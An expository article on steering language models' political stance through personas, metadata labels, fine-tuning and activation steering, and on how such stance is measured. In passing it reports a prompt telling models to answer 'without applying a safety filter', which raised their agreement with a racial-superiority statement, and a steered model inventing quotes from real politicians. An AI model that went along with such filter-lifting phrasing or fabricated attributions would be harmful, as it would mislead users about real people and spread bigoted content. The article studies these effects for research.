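# Steering a Language Model's Stance with Personas and Metadata

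## What it means to condition a model's stance

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write about a political question from more than one side. Users can instruct it to answer as a Green voter or a conservative councillor, and developers can build in a viewpoint by training the model or altering its internal computation. Conditioning a model's stance means supplying information about a supposed speaker or source to change the position the model's text takes on an issue. This information may be a persona, which describes the speaker in anything from one word to a full biography, or metadata, which is structured facts about a text, such as its author's party or its language. Survey researchers use the technique to simulate respondents, and others have used it to draft overviews of what parties think. Both uses depend on the answers resembling the views of real people.

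### One question put to four parties

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities. They asked once for each of the four parties in Switzerland's federal government, each time telling the model that it belonged to that party. The question came from Smartvote, a voting advice website that matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to policy questions. The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 3 on comments that candidates had written for Smartvote, and gave it the same prompts.

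| Party named in the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), condensed | Llama 3 trained on candidates' comments |
|---|---|---|
| SP, Social Democrats (centre-left) | Yes, to promote equal opportunities and reduce inequality; tuition vouchers for poorer pupils can help | "Equal opportunities are the foundation of our state." |
| Die Mitte, The Centre (centrist) | Yes, the party supports this for all pupils; tuition vouchers can help | "Funding is important, but not only for low-income families." |
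| FDP, The Liberals (centre-right) | Yes; tuition vouchers could help | "The cantons are responsible for providing schools." |
| SVP, Swiss People's Party (right-wing) | Yes, to promote equal opportunities and reduce inequality; tuition vouchers for poorer pupils can help | "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution." |

ChatGPT gave word-for-word identical answers for the SP and the SVP. The researchers rated the overlap between ChatGPT's answer and the party's real stance as high for the SP, medium for Die Mitte and low for the FDP and the SVP. The SVP is the largest Swiss party, with 27.9% of the national vote (*Recommender Systems for Democracy*, 2025). When the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the four ChatGPT answers, the error carried over, and the summary described a broad consensus among the major parties. A summary of the trained model's answers described a dispute, partly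 over whether schooling is a matter for the state or for the cantons, the regions that make up the Swiss federation.

This is one question, picked as an illustration, and the overlap ratings are the researchers' own. They rated the trained model's answers high for all four parties, although its answer for the SP doesn't make clear whether the state should do more. ChatGPT has also changed since then. Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, found that GPT-4, with no special training, accurately filled in the Smartvote questionnaire from the perspective of different Swiss parties. According to the University of Zurich's *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice*, the simulated sympathisers clustered by party, and the simulated FDP and SP voters were about as spread out as real ones. Both results can be true, because choosing among fixed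 options is a different task from writing what a party's candidate would write, and probably an easier one.

The four answers probably leaned the same way partly because of the model's default stance, the position it expresses when nobody gives it a persona or metadata. Stammbach and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the short version of the Smartvote questionnaire without any party label, and seven of the twelve best-matching candidates belonged to the Green Liberals (GLP) or their youth wing. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the 2023 questionnaire to 66 models and found that the default was still similar, with the models on average closest to the GLP and Die Mitte. A condition has to move the model from this default, and the SVP is far from it.

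### From p(y | q) to p(y | q, m)

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer y to a question q, where the vertical bar reads "given":

p(y | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Conditioning replaces p(y | q), the probability of answer y to question q, with p(y | q, m), where m is the persona or metadata. In the Swiss prompts, m had two parts, the party and the language of the reply. Many different answers can express the same stance, so the probability of a stance is the sum of p(y | q, m) over all of them. Judging from the four ChatGPT answers, p(y | q, SP) and p(y | q, SVP) were nearly the same distribution, so changing the party made almost no difference.

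The formula does not specify how m enters the model. It can enter in five places: the training text, the prompt, the weights, supplied documents and the activations.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If developers label each training text with information such as its author's party or the website it came from, the model can learn which continuations go with which label. Including one of these labels in a prompt then conditions the model's output on that label.

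An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, is a base model trained further on instructions and good responses. Developers can condition it with a plain request, often placed in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), for example, replaced the default system prompt with an ideological self-description of 70 to 250 words in the second person ("You believe..."), so that the model would respond as that persona instead of describing it. This method is easy to use and needs no access to the model's internals. However, according to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), training for the single role of helpful assistant pulls the model back towards articulate, knowledgeable replies, even when the persona is a six-year-old or a struggling student.

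Fine-tuning can also build a condition into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes. It continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as the candidates' comments in the Swiss case. Because a large model has billions of weights, researchers often freeze them and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead, which changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few numbers to learn. Stammbach and colleagues trained an adapter this way and kept the party label in the prompt, so one model could generate answers for every party. The alternative is to train a separate copy for each party, in which case the user asks only q, and m is encoded entirely in the weights.

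Supplied documents add facts that the model may not have retained from training. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models to rate how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasized various policy issues, on a four-level scale. The models chose the right level in 22.4% of cases, and in 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels for all the parties. They were answering questions about the parties, not speaking as them. Because the added text stated the answer outright, the improvement is the most that a document could produce. With a real manifesto, the model would have to find and interpret the relevant passage.

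The last entry point is inside the model's computation. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes on a revised list. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the usual intervention as h̃ = h + αv, where h is the activations at one layer, v is a direction associated with a trait such as a political stance, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Here m is a vector rather than text. The same intervention can have very different effects on different models. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), it made a base model write partisan text on political prompts, while the instruction-tuned version still produced balanced descriptions.

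### Steerability, consistency and faithfulness

Steerability is how far the expressed stance moves toward the target when the model receives the condition. Consistency is whether the same condition yields the same stance across wordings, answer formats, languages and conversation turns. Faithfulness is whether that stance matches the real group's views, including the disagreements among its members.

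To see how they differ, suppose that 30% of a party's candidates support a proposal, and that three models each support it in 95% of their answers when given no condition. Each model then receives the party's name, once in a German prompt and once in a French one.

| Model | Support, German prompt | Support, French prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | Consistent, but the party's name has no effect |
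| B | 30% | 85% | Steerable and faithful in German, inconsistent across languages |
| C | 0% | 0% | Steerable and consistent, but the party's dissenters have vanished |

Model C deserves the most attention because it would pass any test that checks only whether the answer changed or whether it agrees with the party's majority. Conversely, in the Swiss case, ChatGPT's answer for the SP was faithful, or close to it, without any sign of steerability, because the party's position happened to match the model's default.

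Real models show these gaps too. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) pushed the activations of a small Llama model along a partisan direction. This reliably flipped the model's stance, but the resulting text also attributed plausible, invented statements to real political figures, so the model showed steerability with little faithfulness. A model that responds well to one persona may also not respond to another. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested political personas on eight models with a questionnaire that has an economic and a social axis. The larger models separated the personas more clearly, but a persona that was both left-wing and authoritarian failed to move most of the models toward the authoritarian end.

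Faithfulness comes in degrees. Attia and Chudziak's models were poor at placing a single party on the scale, but they got the order of the parties roughly right. They named the party with the most emphasis out of four in 58.1% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess.

A model's stance can be inconsistent even without a persona. Barmettler also had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda in the country's four national languages, and agreement across the languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4. With a model at the lower end, a researcher who changes the persona and the language together cannot tell which one changed the stance. However, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared several ways of asking for the same stance and found that mismatched answers did not always mean an unstable position, because the model had sometimes avoided the question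 or answered a side issue.

If a prompt fails to steer a model toward a group's views, that is also only weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the group. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found places inside Mistral-7B where the arrangement of American demographic groups mirrored their differences in surveys. Yet swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

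A model's default stance, the view it favours when nobody specifies a perspective, is separate from its ability to argue the opposite view on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make this distinction in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* and show that training can damage both. They fine-tuned models toward one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. The default shifted to the trained side early, and as training continued the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view, and outright refusal explained little of it.

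### Typical view, spread of views, or all views

Even with a perfectly steerable model, someone has to choose the target, and "what the group thinks" can mean several things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three goals for systems that serve people who disagree. In steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified perspective. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a reference population does. In Overton pluralism, it presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

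*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference between Overton, distributional and steerable approaches with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton answer sets out all three positions. A distributional model, asked many times, gives each position in proportion to its support among residents. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility gives one answer based on that priority.

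The steerable and distributional goals conflict when members of a group disagree. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) have the model choose the single most probable answer given a demographic label and a question. They count it as correct if it is the group's most common answer. Asked as a "liberal" about government help for people in need, their model picks "Should provide more assistance". If a group splits 55 to 45, a model with a perfect score on this test always gives the majority's answer and never gives the other 45%'s answer. That may be fine for stating a party's official line, but not for simulating a survey, where the aim is p(y | q, m) ≈ p_H(y | q, m), with p_H standing for the shares among real people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a large gap on one question, where 20.1% of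 human respondents chose "Not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the model's answers.

A model can also match the overall shares while misrepresenting the groups within a population. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size support an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Anyone who claims that a model represents "the Swiss" or "SVP voters" therefore has to name the population and check the model at that level.

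Sorensen and colleagues point out a weakness in each goal. Broad labels invite stereotypes. Matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion, and someone must first decide which population counts. Listing all reasonable views requires judging which views are reasonable, and poor judgment produces false balance. The Swiss summaries also have a practical problem, since an overview built from party answers repeats any errors in those answers.

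Ordinary chatbot training favours some of these goals over others. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that it repackages diversity more than it removes it, by combining in one longer answer content that a base model would spread over several. That suits a reader who wants an overview, but is less useful to someone simulating a thousand separate voters. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* finds that instruction tuning leaves models harder to steer than base models and worse at matching distributions, although the base models were poor at following instructions.

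## How a conditioned stance is measured

To test whether a model represents a party or group accurately, researchers need a record of what the real people said or did and a score that compares the model's output with that record. They also need to check that the result holds when the wording changes. The record usually comes from a voting advice application, parliamentary votes, manifestos or an opinion survey, and the choice of source limits what the test can prove.

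### Records of real positions

Voting advice applications record positions that politicians have stated themselves. Before a Swiss election, candidates can answer 30 or 75 Smartvote questions and add comments, and 85% of them have a profile on the site, according to Stammbach and colleagues. Researchers can therefore check a model against their answers issue by issue and see how much a party's candidates disagree. The answers don't show what candidates do once elected. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* that such questionnaires typically contain only 20 to 65 statements, all picked by experts.

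Parliamentary votes show how parties behave, and they cover far more issues. Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They asked models to vote on each motion after reading only the part that proposes action, because the preamble often argues for it. However, a party may oppose a proposal it likes in order to protect a coalition, and its vote doesn't reveal that motive. These benchmarks also record only one position per party, which hides any dissenters.

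Chen and colleagues used the motions to test whether a party's name changes a model's vote. Their Entity Bias Index is the percentage of motions a model supports when the prompt attributes them to a party, minus the percentage it supports when the prompt names no party. If a model backs 60 of 100 motions without a name and 45 of them with one, the index is −15. In all three countries, support dropped most clearly for right-conservative and far-right parties, especially with GPT-4o mini. Unlike a model given a persona, the model here was judging the party's motion, not voting as the party. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the index can be zero even if many votes changed.

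Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models vote as politicians. The test covered 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. Each prompt described the member and included anonymised speeches from the debate. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a model could get most of them right by always voting yes.

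The researchers therefore reported a weighted F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's predictions of one type of vote that are correct, with recall, the share of actual votes of that type that the model correctly predicts. A program that always votes in favour has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for votes in favour and 0 for votes against and abstentions. The average of these three scores, weighted by how common each type of vote is, is about 0.67. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793. It almost never predicted an abstention and did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum.

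The speeches in the prompt weren't the main source of the model's success. When the researchers replaced them with generated speeches arguing the opposite, the score of a version that answered without written reasoning fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Newer models might have seen the results of past votes in their training data, so Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3, whose training data ended before the first vote.

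Manifestos contain a party's official line, but the usual way of coding them measures how much the party wrote about each issue, not which side it took. In the Manifesto Project's data, which Attia and Chudziak used for Japan and South Korea, trained coders split each manifesto into short statements, assign each statement to a policy category and report each category's share of the text. The category names can also be misleading. "Economic Goals" covers only general statements that don't fit a more specific category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models confidently rated "Economic Goals" a core priority for such parties, and Attia and Chudziak excluded the category from their main results.

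Of these records, only opinion surveys cover ordinary supporters, so a claim about SVP voters can't be tested with Smartvote answers, which come from candidates. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) took stances from the Pew Research Center's American panel surveys, choosing questions on which paired groups, such as liberals and conservatives, differed most. Surveys give the share of a group behind each answer, so a model's output can be checked against the spread of views as well as the typical view. However, multiple-choice surveys provide no text in the respondents' own words to compare with a model's essay.

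### Scores for generated text

When a model writes freely, a person or another model has to judge which stance the text takes. Liu and colleagues had models write statements in the voice of a persona with a given stance, and GPT-4 then chose whether each statement better supported that stance or its opposite. Their steerability score is the percentage of statements judged to support the persona's stance. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 96.3%. Many of the disagreements involved statements that had little to do with the stance or mentioned both sides.

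This score measures the model's stance after conditioning, so seeing how far the stance moved requires comparing the score with the model's default. The default should be measured on the same kind of task, because multiple-choice answers barely predicted these scores.

A simpler check is whether a model gives different parties different answers. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together:

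J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"The state should fund schools" and "The cantons should fund schools" share four of six distinct words, so their word-overlap similarity is 0.67. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses its stance, but the two versions share five of six distinct words and score 0.83. Low overlap also doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because a model could produce a different wrong answer for each party.

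MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*, compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It registers two kinds of error: writing things that people would hardly write, and failing to write things that they do. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
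2. An algorithm groups similar embeddings from both collections into clusters.
3. The share of texts in each cluster gives one distribution for the human texts, P, and one for the model's, Q.
4. The method compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P|R) = Σ P log(P/R), which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each λ gives one point on a curve:

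(exp(−c · KL(Q|R)), exp(−c · KL(P|R)))

Here c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and its maximum of 1 occurs only when P and Q are the same. Suppose human answers fall evenly into two clusters, P = (0.5, 0.5), and the model writes only the first kind, Q = (1, 0). Comparing P directly with Q would give an infinite divergence, because Q assigns no probability to the second cluster. With λ = 0.5 the mixture is (0.75, 0.25), and with c = 1 the point on the curve is (0.75, 0.87), compared with (1, 1) for identical collections.

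A MAUVE score computed over all parties together does not measure whether each answer fits its party. If a model swapped all the SP's answers with the SVP's, the combined collection of texts would stay the same, and so would the score. Stammbach and colleagues reported MAUVE and word overlap, and their best trained model came out ahead on both. They also had people judge the answers, which provides their most direct evidence of whether each party received its own position.

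Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, designed two scores for speeches written as British politicians, and both do depend on the party. Party Alignment is the similarity between a generated speech s and the average embedding of the party's real speeches, c_p:

Party Alignment(s, p) = sim(s, c_p)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a speech pointing in exactly the same direction as the average scores 1. Political Spectrum Alignment (PSA) uses averages for political orientations, numbered from −6 for the far left through 0 for the centre to +6 for the far right. It finds the orientation whose average speech is closest to the generated one, then reduces the similarity according to the distance Δ between that orientation and the intended one:

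PSA = sim(s, c_closest) × max(0, 1 − Δ/12)

If a speech meant to be far-left is closest to the centrist average, with a similarity of 0.8, its score is 0.8 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.4. If it is closest to the far-right average, its score is 0. The formula favours centrist speeches, which never lose more than half their similarity because no orientation is more than six steps from the centre.

Both scores measure resemblance. A speech that used Labour's usual phrases about public services but ended by supporting a cut would probably still be close to Labour's average. A speech that correctly stated the party's position on a subject it rarely discusses might score poorly. Koniaris and colleagues found higher scores on most of their measures after fine-tuning, but these don't establish that the models took the right positions. They also calculated a stability score, 100 / (1 + σ/μ), where σ is the standard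 deviation of a score across parties and μ is its mean. This measures consistency across parties, so a model that imitated every party equally badly would get 100.

### Rewording the question

A model that responds to the content of a policy statement should give the same answer to a paraphrase and the opposite answer to a negated version. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, one version negated with "not", and one version that used a word of opposite meaning. They also swapped the order of the answer labels. They sampled 30 answers to every prompt and accepted a stance only if the answers leaned clearly one way.

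On paraphrases, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was about as consistent as people, with agreement of 0.89 against their 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Negation was much harder. Complete reversal would score close to −1, but the model scored −0.36 and the human participants −0.69. The smallest models did no better on negation than random answers. All these models are old, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites more recent work that found a similar pattern on questions from the World Values Survey. Larger models were generally more consistent, but every model's answers still changed with paraphrasing and the order of the options.

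Negated statements also help to show whether a model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. This habit can make a model look left-wing. Ceron and colleagues simulated a respondent who agreed with everything, and it matched left-wing and centrist parties more than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties tend to reject the statements in these questionnaires. The researchers therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models still matched left-wing parties best.

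Ratings on a scale can also be unreliable. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer as an average social media user and rate how much they would support a post. The study then reworded the prompt and reversed the five-point scale. After correcting for the reversal, ratings of tweets still differed by 1.05 points on average. The study made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

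Averaging over wordings gives a steadier estimate but can hide how much the answers vary with wording. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used a majority vote over paraphrases and acknowledges that this can conceal a two-to-one split. *Whose Side Are You On?* varies the task as well as the wording, with five direct questions about each politician's post and two requests to write a reply or comment.

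### The Political Compass Test

Many studies of political personas use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier papers had used prompts meant to force models to pick an option. Without such prompts, even the most compliant of the ten models tested gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and several gave no valid answers. The models usually replied that they had no personal opinions, and often added arguments for both sides.

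The models' forced answers were unstable. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. When the models wrote freely, GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

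*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, but concedes that fixed choices lose much of the detail. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for using the test to measure broad directions, but not exact coordinates. The coordinates also come without answers from any real party or group for comparison, so the test can show that a persona moved a model, but not that the model's new position matches the views of real people of that kind.

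### Three hundred ways of giving one test

Debevc and colleagues kept the same questionnaire but varied the model and the persona. They tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. Each model answered without a persona and with each of five personas: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist.

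For every model, persona and level of numerical precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per weight), the researchers sampled 300 of 134,400 possible configurations. These varied the language (14 in all), introductory text, instructions, order of question and options, answer symbols, arrangement of options, and the length and wording of the persona. The researchers read the model's probability for each of the four answers directly, which avoided the randomness of generated text.

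The website doesn't publish its scoring rule, so the team submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires and worked the rule out from the results. On 50 questionnaires held back for checking, the reconstructed rule's typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement and the social score by 0.47. Random answers therefore give noisier economic scores, with a variance of 3.91 against 1.54 for social scores.

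The total variance of a coordinate C has two parts, where s is one configuration of the test:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The total variance in a model's stance is the sum of response entropy and prompt sensitivity. Response entropy arises when the model divides its probability among several answers to the same prompt. Prompt sensitivity arises when different prompts produce different average positions. If two prompts give averages of −2 and −4, each with an internal variance of 1, then response entropy is 1, prompt sensitivity is 1, and the total variance is 2.

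Economic scores had more response entropy and social scores more unexplained prompt sensitivity, so the totals were similar. Language was one of the largest outside influences, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but it rarely changed the personas' relative positions. Numerical precision had the least effect. For the four largest models, making the answers less random reduced response entropy but increased prompt sensitivity, so the total stayed roughly the same. The results of a study that uses one prompt and always takes the most likely answer can therefore look more stable than they are.

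The team averaged the results from the original order with results from versions that reversed the order of the answers, the order of the answer symbols, or both, so uniformly random answers land at the centre, (0, 0). A model that always picks the first position also lands there, because it gives opposite answers in the mirrored versions and these cancel. In the original order alone, always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks firmly authoritarian. A model that always agrees, wherever that option appears, can still score away from the centre.

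A score near the centre may therefore reflect moderate views or no real response to the statements. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues measured how often a model's most likely answer pointed towards the persona's target. The rate expected by chance is 0.50. Each cell below gives the economic figure first and the social figure second.

| Model | Libertarian left | Libertarian right | Authoritarian left | Authoritarian right |
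|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.66 |
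| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.75 |

The table leaves out Gemma 3 1B, which scored at chance on both axes with every persona, so its scores near the centre don't indicate centrist views. The personas' scores separated more clearly in larger models. Gemma 3 12B had a default economic score of −2.73, which rose to +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and fell to −7.42 with a Marxist one. Longer persona descriptions pushed the larger models further towards the extremes but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

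The centrist persona stayed close to the default and mainly softened the answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of "strongly" answers to economic statements fell from 0.61 to 0.21, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.64.

In a separate English test, the models wrote a reply before choosing an option. Qwen's results varied less in reasoning mode, with a typical spread on the social axis 0.56 times that of the ordinary mode, but its economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left. One introductory text included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When no persona was used, this text raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a scale from 0 to 3.

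Large movements on the compass did not produce proportionally large changes on other tasks. In hate-speech detection, the predicted probability of hate speech varied across personas with a standard deviation of no more than 0.14. In a small sentiment test with 30 topics, political personas other than the centrist one lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points.

The authoritarian-left persona worked only on the economic axis. Leaving out the smallest model, on average 74% of economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. Larger models did give authoritarian answers when the persona was right-wing, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining authoritarian and left-wing views. Refusals don't explain it, since a search for refusal phrases flagged only 0.04% of the written replies to social statements.

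Some replies point to a problem with the test. Speaking as an authoritarian left-winger, Gemma 3 27B rejected the statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test counts that answer as libertarian, but a real authoritarian socialist might well give it too. Debevc and colleagues could not determine whether training data, safety training or the questionnaire's coding caused the failure. Survey answers from people who hold this combination of views would help show whether the model portrayed the persona badly or the question was badly coded.

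## Labelling training text with its source

A persona prompt relies on whatever links between speakers and opinions a model learned from unlabelled text. Conditional pretraining builds such links deliberately by putting a label, such as a website's address, before each training text.

### From news metadata to control codes

An early example is Grover, a news-writing model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built to study machine-made disinformation and how to detect it. They treated an article as five fields and modelled them together:

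p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

Markers around each field let Grover generate any field from the others, for example a body from a domain (the website's name), date and headline. In training, the researchers left out individual fields 10% of the time and everything except the body 35% of the time, so Grover also learned to write without metadata.

Metadata helped Grover predict real articles. It lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, to 8.7 for the largest version. But in one demonstration, Grover wrote an anti-vaccine article in the style of the New York Times. It took the style from the domain and the claim from the headline, so the article sounded like the New York Times but took a position the newspaper would be unlikely to publish.

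In the same year, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text and began each training sequence with a control code. Most codes named a source, such as Wikipedia, Books or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c.

Changing the code could change the stance. Under the Wikipedia code, the model completed "Anarchism is" with a definition, "a political philosophy that advocates the abolition of all forms of hierarchy". Under the Books code, it called anarchism "the only true and practical form of Socialism". This is a single pair of examples, and the researchers didn't count how often such differences appeared.

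Web addresses, including invented ones, also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses, identical except for the year, for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

The same model can estimate which source a text probably came from, using Bayes' rule:

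p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior probability p(c). For "Global warming is a lie." the three most likely sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The forum for simple explanations also came first for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", written without a full stop. The researchers explain that competing claims often appear in the same places. A forum where people argue is therefore a poor label for a stance, even if it identifies the topic well.

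### How surrounding text changes an unlabelled model's stance

Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction is an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each one seems:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, source) p(source | context)

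Suppose there are only two sources. Source A supports a policy with probability 0.9 and source B with probability 0.2.

| Situation | Belief in source A | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| No label, and the context fits both sources equally | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 |
| Label A | 1 | 0.9 |
| No label, and the context sounds like source B | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 |

If the model starts with equal belief in A and B, the context only has to be nine times as likely to come from B as from A for its belief in A to fall to 0.1. B's vocabulary, or a complaint about something else that B's readers often make, could be enough, even if the context never mentions the policy. An unlabelled model can therefore move from mild support to clear opposition without reading any argument against the policy. Later text can also outweigh a persona written in the prompt if the model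 treats the persona as one more clue about the source.

A label fixes only p(source | context), the belief about the source. The other term, p(next | context, source), still depends on the context, since source A might write differently after a hostile passage. The formula also describes an ideal predictor, whereas a real model reads the label as part of the text and may not weigh it correctly.

In principle, labels also preserve disagreement within a source. The model learns how often source A takes each position, so if 10% of A's texts oppose a policy, a well-trained model given label A should oppose it 10% of the time.

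### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web text with a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It has three steps:

1. Take the domain from each document's web address and put it in front of the document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line.
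2. For the first 90% of training, have the model read the label and the document but compute the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, only on the document. In early tests, also training the model to predict the label slightly lowered its performance.
3. For the last 10%, the cooldown, continue on different documents without labels.

MeCo includes a cooldown because most users won't supply an address. The researchers compared four versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, each trained on 160 billion tokens, and tested them without labels on ten standard benchmarks. Ordinary training gave an average score of 55.7, and labelling every document gave 50.3. Mixing 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave 56.4, and MeCo gave 56.7. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score, so MeCo used a third less data.

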